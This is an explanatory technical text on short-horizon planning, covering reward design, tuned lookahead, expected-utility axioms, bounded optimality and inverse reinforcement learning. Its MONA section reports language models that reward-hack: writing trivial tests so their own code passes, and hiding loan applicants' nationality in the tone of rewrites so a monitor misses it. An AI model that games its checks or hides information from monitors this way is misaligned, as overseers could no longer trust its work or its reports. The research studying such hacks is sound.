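For example, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird that hunts for worms in three corridors a reward with two parts. The first is for eating a worm. The second is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it favours actions the bird hasn't tried recently. They then searched for the weights that led to the most worms eaten. With a lookahead of one to seven steps, the second part kept the bird exploring systematically when no worm was within its horizon. In some cases,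 the better reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of lookahead. With eight steps, the planner could always find a worm, and changing the reward no longer helped.

Another experiment used a bird that could plan as far ahead as it needed but could see a worm only when standing on it and had no memory of where it had searched.

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 6.0 |
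| Planner with the designer's reward | 0.009 |
| Planner with the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Planner with a memory of where it has searched | 115.3 |

With the designer's reward, the planner ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than an agent acting at random. Its model could not represent that a place it had just found empty was still empty, so it probably kept going back to the same places. The best reward gave worms a weight of only 0.147 and untried actions a weight of 0.989. The planner ate thousands of times more worms with this reward than with the designer's because the reward weighted exploring more heavily than eating.

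A reward like this can favour one of two routes that have the same start state, end state and number of steps, which a terminal value can't do because it is the same for both. That doesn't help a planner that evaluates its short search exactly and has exact terminal values, because its choices are already optimal. But in the mazes with pits, where the planner sampled outcomes, Sorg and colleagues found that designed rewards beat the best terminal values at every depth they tested. With UCT, the designed rewards came close to the optimum at every depth, while terminal values helped less as the search got deeper.

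The first experiments searched for the reward by trying many candidates in simulation. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, instead adjusts the reward while the agent is acting. The method treats the planner as a fixed procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, then calculates how a small change in each reward would change the designer's return. In a version of the worm task where six steps of lookahead were enough for the best possible result, planners with shorter horizons also came close to it, provided that the reward could differ for every situation and action.

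The method worked even with a model that left out the walls between the corridors, but learning took more than ten times as long. With this model, deeper planning slowed learning further because the planner relied more on the model's incorrect predictions.

A reward tuned for one planner can be wrong for a better one. If an engineer later gives the bird a memory, the large weight on untried actions could send it away from worms it could reach directly.

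### Tuning a deterministic lookahead

A designer can also adjust inputs other than the reward. The operations researcher Warren Powell recommends keeping a simple lookahead that treats forecasts as certain, but adding adjustable factors to it. The designer tries different values for these factors in a simulator that includes the randomness and keeps those with the best average result.

Suppose a shop plans its fresh-food deliveries a week ahead. The forecast for each day is 10 crates, but actual demand is 6, 10 or 14 crates with equal probability. A crate costs 2 if the shop orders it in advance and 10 by emergency delivery, and unsold crates spoil. A planner that treats the forecast as certain orders 10 crates. This costs 20 per day, plus 40 for four emergency crates one day in three, for an average of 33.3 per day.

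Now the designer multiplies the forecast by a factor before passing it to the planner. In simulation, a factor of 1.2 lowers the average cost to 30.7, 1.4 lowers it to 28, and 1.5 raises it again to 30, so the designer picks 1.4. The planner then places the best order, even though it falsely assumes that the shop will sell exactly 14 crates every day.

The same approach can offset a short horizon. A planner that schedules a battery over the next 24 hours will tend to empty it by the end, just as the heating controller's plan lets the building cool. An engineer can require a minimum charge at the end of the plan and tune that minimum in simulation.

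Tuned factors depend on the conditions in the simulator. If the shop's demand settled at exactly 10 crates a day, the factor of 1.4 would waste 8 a day, and the designer would have to tune it again.

### Short horizons as a safeguard

All these methods try to account for rewards that lie beyond a short horizon. If the written reward is wrong, however, the designer may want the planner to miss some of them. Suppose the 10 on the right-hand path at the fork comes from a faulty sensor and is worth nothing to the designer. A planner that looks eight steps ahead goes right and achieves nothing, while one that looks five steps ahead goes left and earns a reward of 1 that the designer does value.

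Earning a high reward in a way the designer doesn't want is called reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff and may look harmless on its own. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to maximize

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

at each step, without regard to later rewards. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

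Approval takes the place of a terminal value in one-step lookahead. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the optimal value of what follows, the agent's policy is optimal. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, for the same reason that a rollout planner does at least as well as its base policy. But both results concern performance on the written reward. If the agent can hack that reward, an exact value would include the reward gained by hacking, so the approval has to come from the overseer's own judgement.

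They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. A language model or a calculated value function stood in for the human overseer.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The first step earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct, even if they were too easy. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests, which made the second step easy. This model earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. Both models were rewarded by the same rules at each step, but with MONA the reward for the code didn't influence how the model learned to write tests.

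In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, the applicant's cash flow indicated the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time, and nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, which was not detected by a monitor for mentions of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model can without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

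The monitor's penalty didn't cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting is a small grid where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. By blocking the camera, the agent can push in both boxes and earn a reward of nearly 2 instead of nearly 1. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in data the researchers released, ordinary training led to this hack 91.5 per cent of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

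The researchers also varied the horizon in the grid. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough for the intended behaviour, and longer horizons led to the hack. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.

### Where the approval comes from

Hacking returned when the approval depended on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on a rollout, in which a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from the agent's summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led this copy to the rewarded decision, so nationality again determined who got a loan. The agent still optimized only one step, but the rollout made the approval for that step depend on the later reward.

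MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The designer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Removing the incentive for long-term hacks doesn't guarantee a model won't attempt them, since it may have learned to do so elsewhere or found a hack by luck.

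An overseer for real tasks would probably have to rely on learned judgements. Heath tested this on the camera task by training one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, then using the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to hack anything. Most configurations had only one training run, and the best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognize a hack.

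The main objection to MONA is that the agent's foresight can't go far beyond the overseer's. If the right path really does lead to the 10 but the overseer doesn't know it, the agent goes left and gets 9 less than it could have. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but they don't recommend the method for current systems, where they expect developers can detect and correct most reward hacking.

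An overseer could get better foresight by consulting a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. In the loan task, however, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

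## Can a simplified planner still be described as maximizing expected utility?

Saying that a planner maximizes expected utility can mean that it calculates the expected utility of each action and picks the action with the highest. It can also mean only that the planner chooses as if it did this, however it actually works. For example, a table that stores the best move for every chess position makes the same choices as an exact planner without calculating expected utilities.

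The as-if claim has precise conditions. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities. They proved that some utility function represents an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate:

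- Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

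A single choice can't refute the claim that a planner acts as if it maximizes expected utility. When the short-sighted robot at the fork goes left for a reward of 1, its utility function might rank that reward above the reward of 10 on the right. A better test is to offer the planner the same outcomes in several tasks and check whether one utility function explains all its choices.

A planner with a fixed discount factor maximizes expected utility if it solves its problem exactly. Each time it replans, it maximizes the expected value of the same discounted sum, which is the right objective for a world that may end at every step. A planner that adds up rewards until a fixed date also maximizes expected utility, for a task that stops on that date.

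### Best-case planning as extreme risk-seeking

The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan lets the planner choose the outcome of each action. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, describes a family of utility functions that leads to this behaviour in the limit. If a run has total reward r, its utility is

u(r) = bʳ, with b greater than 1

Each extra unit of reward adds more utility than the one before, so the agent seeks risk. In one of Koenig's examples, a delivery robot can take a route that always takes 344 seconds, or one that takes 120 seconds if a door is open and 576 if it is closed. The door is equally likely to be open or closed, so the second route averages 348 seconds, and a robot that minimizes average time chooses the first. But if the value of the delivery halves every five minutes, the second route has the higher expected utility, 0.51 compared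 with 0.45.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the certain reward that the agent considers equally good. For this family it is

log_b ( p₁bʳ¹ + p₂bʳ² + … )

When b is close to 1, this is close to the average reward. When b is very large, the term with the highest reward, m, outweighs all the others, and the formula gives about m + log_b p, where p is the probability of that reward. As b grows, log_b p approaches zero, so the result approaches m. The agent then acts as if the best possible outcome were certain, however unlikely it is.

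The robot's jammed door opens on one push in a hundred, while the detour takes three steps. If each step has a reward of −1, pushing until the door opens has an expected utility of 0.01/(b − 0.99).

| b | Certain number of steps as good as pushing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 100 | Detour |
| 2 | 6.7 | Detour |
| 10 | 2.95 | Push |
| 1,000 | 1.67 | Push |
| Limit | 1 | Push |

The robot switches to pushing when b is about 9.5, which means that finishing one step sooner multiplies a run's utility by about 9.5. Maximizing the expected value of b⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of steps to the goal, is the same as maximizing expected discounted reward with a discount factor of 1/b and a single reward of 1 at the goal. In such tasks, extremely heavy discounting therefore leads to the same choices as best-case planning.

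The limit itself is not expected-utility maximization, because it violates continuity. A best-case planner prefers 10 to 5 and 5 to 0, but it values any lottery with some chance of 10 at the full 10, so no mixture of 10 and 0 is exactly as good as 5. The rule that puts the probability of success before cost also violates continuity, because no reduction in cost can make up for an added risk of failure. In a problem with finitely many policies, a large enough b reproduces the best-case planner's choices, except where best cases tie, but no single b does so in every problem.

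### Choices that no single utility function explains

A planner that assumes the most likely outcome will occur fails in a different way. In the climber problem, a safe descent has a probability of 60 per cent, so this planner chooses to climb down without the ladder. Suppose an engineer then splits the safe descent into landing on the grass and landing on the path, each with a probability of 30 per cent. The fatal fall, at 40 per cent, is now the most likely outcome, so the planner chooses to call for help. The danger hasn't changed, and an expected-utility maximizer that assigns both landings the same utility would make the same choice with either model.

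With a moving horizon, the planner maximizes an expected utility at each step, but the utility function changes as the window moves. In the endless task, the planner with a five-step window waits forever for the growing prize and gets nothing, although it could have taken a prize of 5 at step 5. If the prize disappeared after step 5, the same planner would take it at step 5, so it ranks that prize above getting nothing. No utility function over these outcomes fits its behavior in both tasks.

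*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) includes an axiom called dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank plans for later steps the same way just before and just after it acts. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) shows that a moving horizon can cause inconsistency of this kind in a simple investment task. It adds that a planner that predicts its own replanning has to look so far ahead that the moving horizon almost disappears.

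Hindsight averaging can make a planner refuse a gamble in one form and accept it in another. A hindsight planner prefers a sure 0.6 to a bet with an even chance of 1 or nothing, because the bet involves no later choice and so is correctly valued at 0.5. But it gives up the same 0.6 to enter the room with the hidden coin, where any guess has the same even chance of 1 or nothing. Any utility function over payments gives both gambles the same expected utility, so none can explain both choices.

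Rollouts can cause a similar contradiction. The robot outside the corridor would choose a reward of 1 over 0.1 if offered both directly. Yet it takes the 0.1, even though replanning would almost certainly have led it to the reward of 1 at the far end.

We can describe these planners as expected-utility maximizers if we define utility over whole histories instead of outcomes. A history gets a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the planner would take, and 0 otherwise. The planner then maximizes expected utility, but so would a broken planner with a utility function built the same way.

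In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system can be interpreted as if it held beliefs about its environment and acted to maximize the probability of some success event. The interpretation may be trivial. For example, if the system supposedly believes that success is certain whatever it does, any behaviour is optimal. Many systems have several such interpretations, which they regard as perspectives an observer may choose.

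A utility function built from the planner's own actions predicts nothing, because the observer has to know what the planner does in every situation before writing the function down. A discount factor is a single number, so an observer can estimate it from some choices and use it to predict others. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour across all levels of competence, so a poor planner can still count as pursuing a goal. The measure can also give a high score to a policy that minimizes the utility, though the paper suggests a correction. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such definitions are still too permissive without further conditions.

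### When a reward and a discount represent preferences

Some expected-utility maximizers have preferences that no combination of step-by-step rewards and a discount can represent. The GUBS planner, for example, maximizes the expected utility of whole runs, but it prefers policy A at the start and policy B after five costly steps. Bowling and colleagues explain that the four axioms alone do yield a reward for each step, equal to the change in the utility of the history so far. This solution is trivial because calculating the reward can require remembering the entire history.

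To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two lotteries over histories, let t be one step of experience, and let t·A mean that t happens first and A follows. With p = 1/(1 + γ(t)), the agent must be indifferent between

p (t·A) + (1 − p) B and p (t·B) + (1 − p) A

The axiom means that putting t first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function of the form

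u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is any history and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent maximizes total or average reward. If it is a constant below 1, the agent discounts in the usual way, and a value of 0 marks the end of an episode. The GUBS planner violates the axiom because multiplying a difference by a number that isn't negative can't reverse a preference. Adding the accumulated cost to the state avoids the problem.

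In principle, a designer could use the axiom to find the right discount. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 0, and waiting takes one step with no reward. One lottery gives A after the wait with probability p and B immediately otherwise. The other gives B after the wait with probability p and A immediately otherwise. If the designer is indifferent at p = 2/3, γ is 0.5, because both lotteries are then worth 3.33. If the designer is indifferent at p = 1/2, waiting doesn't matter to them and γ is 1. If an engineer then lowers γ from 1 to 0.99 to make the calculation easier, the planner's preferences will differ from the designer's.

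Pitis starts from preferences over policies and uses seven axioms, including dynamic consistency. The resulting utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy π is

U(s, a, π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[ U(s′, π) ]

Here the discount Γ can vary with the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb up. Pitis also assigns utilities to plans that switch paths. These preferences satisfy all seven axioms, but no fixed discount can represent them if each path is a single state. At γ = 0.9, rewards that give the best plans their correct values wrongly make staying on the middle path worth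 more than staying on the high one.

Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function correctly gives the best policy and its value. An exact planner could use that reward safely, but a simplified planner often has to choose between suboptimal policies, which the reward may rank in the wrong order.

Both sets of axioms require that the designer can compare any two prospects. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who encodes goals as rewards must therefore reject incomparable and incommensurable values.

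### Whose objective is it?

Lattimore and Hutter treat the horizon as part of what the agent values. They write that an agent with a moving window "only cares about the future up to H time-steps away". On this view, the planner that waits forever makes no mistake at any single step. The view makes it easy to predict what the planner will do in a new task, but it also treats limits on computing time as preferences. If an engineer installs a faster computer and raises the horizon from 5 to 50 steps, it seems odd to say that the agent has new values.

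In *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, Powell (2019) describes sequential decision problems as a search over policies, which are functions that choose a decision from what is known at the time. The objective stays fixed, and a short lookahead defines one policy to test against it. The shop multiplies its forecast by 1.4 because this lowers its average cost, not because it wants to sell 14 crates a day. A planner's horizon or discount can also be a setting of this kind. Planning loss rests on the same view, because it measures every policy by the designer's objective. The weakness of this view is that good results in a simulator don't show how the policy will behave in situations the simulator leaves out.

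Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, also keep the utility function outside the agent, but they compare programs because calculation takes time. They contrast two standards:

perfect rationality: choose f to maximize V(f, E)

bounded optimality: choose l to maximize V(l, M, E), where machine M can run l

Here f is any rule from observations to actions, l is a program, and V is the expected utility earned in the environments E. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would find the best move but lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them gets the best expected results under tournament rules. Such a program is bounded-optimal even if it evaluates many positions incorrectly.

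Russell and Subramanian apply this standard to machines such as mail sorters, which must act before the next letter arrives. In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the value is zero if no answer is ready by then. Running the procedures in that order gives an average value of 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the 5-second procedure alone and 0.21 for the 7-second one alone. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure would average 0.455 and the middle one 0.375.

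A short lookahead can be the best program for a slow computer but a poor one for a fast computer. A designer who chooses the best program for the computer available has maximized expected utility, even if the program's own choices fit no plausible utility function. This standard is demanding, because an engineer who tests five horizons and keeps the best has not shown that no other program would do better.

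### Inferring goals from a simplified planner

The difference between a planner's goal and its method also matters when inferring the goal from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains an agent's actions, usually assuming that the agent plans almost optimally.

Suppose an observer sees the robot go left at the fork and knows that the left path gives a reward of 1 at step 2, while the right path gives an unknown reward X at step 8. If the robot plans exactly with γ = 0.99, its choice implies that X is at most 1.06. With γ = 0.5, X could be as high as 64. If the robot looks only five steps ahead, the observer can infer nothing about X from its choice.

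*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a slightly wrong model of the agent can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also covers wrong parameters in that model. At the fork, a small error in γ can have a large effect when the delay is long. If X arrived 100 steps after the reward on the left, changing the assumed γ from 0.99 to 0.98 would raise the upper limit on X from 2.7 to 7.5.

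*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model that infers an agent's preferences together with its planning faults. The short-sighted agents in the paper use hyperbolic discounting rather than a cut-off horizon, so they may choose a nearby temptation over a better option further away. A sophisticated agent, which foresees the temptation, may take a detour to avoid it.

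In one experiment, an agent in a small grid town chose where to eat three times. It went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, it took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop. A model that assumed the agent was time-consistent inferred that it preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as random noise. Evans and colleagues' model, which allowed for time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent also thought it preferred the café.

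The human result is weak evidence, since 27 answers out of 50 could easily be chance. There was also no independent record of the agent's preferences. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard and called for alternatives. Still, the two models led to opposite conclusions from the same behaviour because they were built on different assumptions about how the agent plans.

More varied observations can help distinguish a planner's goals from its horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but use different discount factors. It reports that an observer can identify the reward function and the discount factors in many applications, although simple extensions of existing methods may wrongly assign several experts the same discount factor.

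*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent is nearly optimal from the start. It proves guarantees for some inference methods, and impossibility results for others, when the agent's behaviour improves over time. A planner with a permanently short horizon need not improve, so waiting for better behaviour won't reveal its goal.

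A wrong reward function can be good enough for an observer who only wants to imitate the agent, provided it reproduces the same actions. But the error can lead an observer who wants to help to give bad guidance. For example, an assistant that can plan eight steps ahead, but has inferred that the right-hand path is worth less than 1, will keep sending the robot left and miss the reward of 10.
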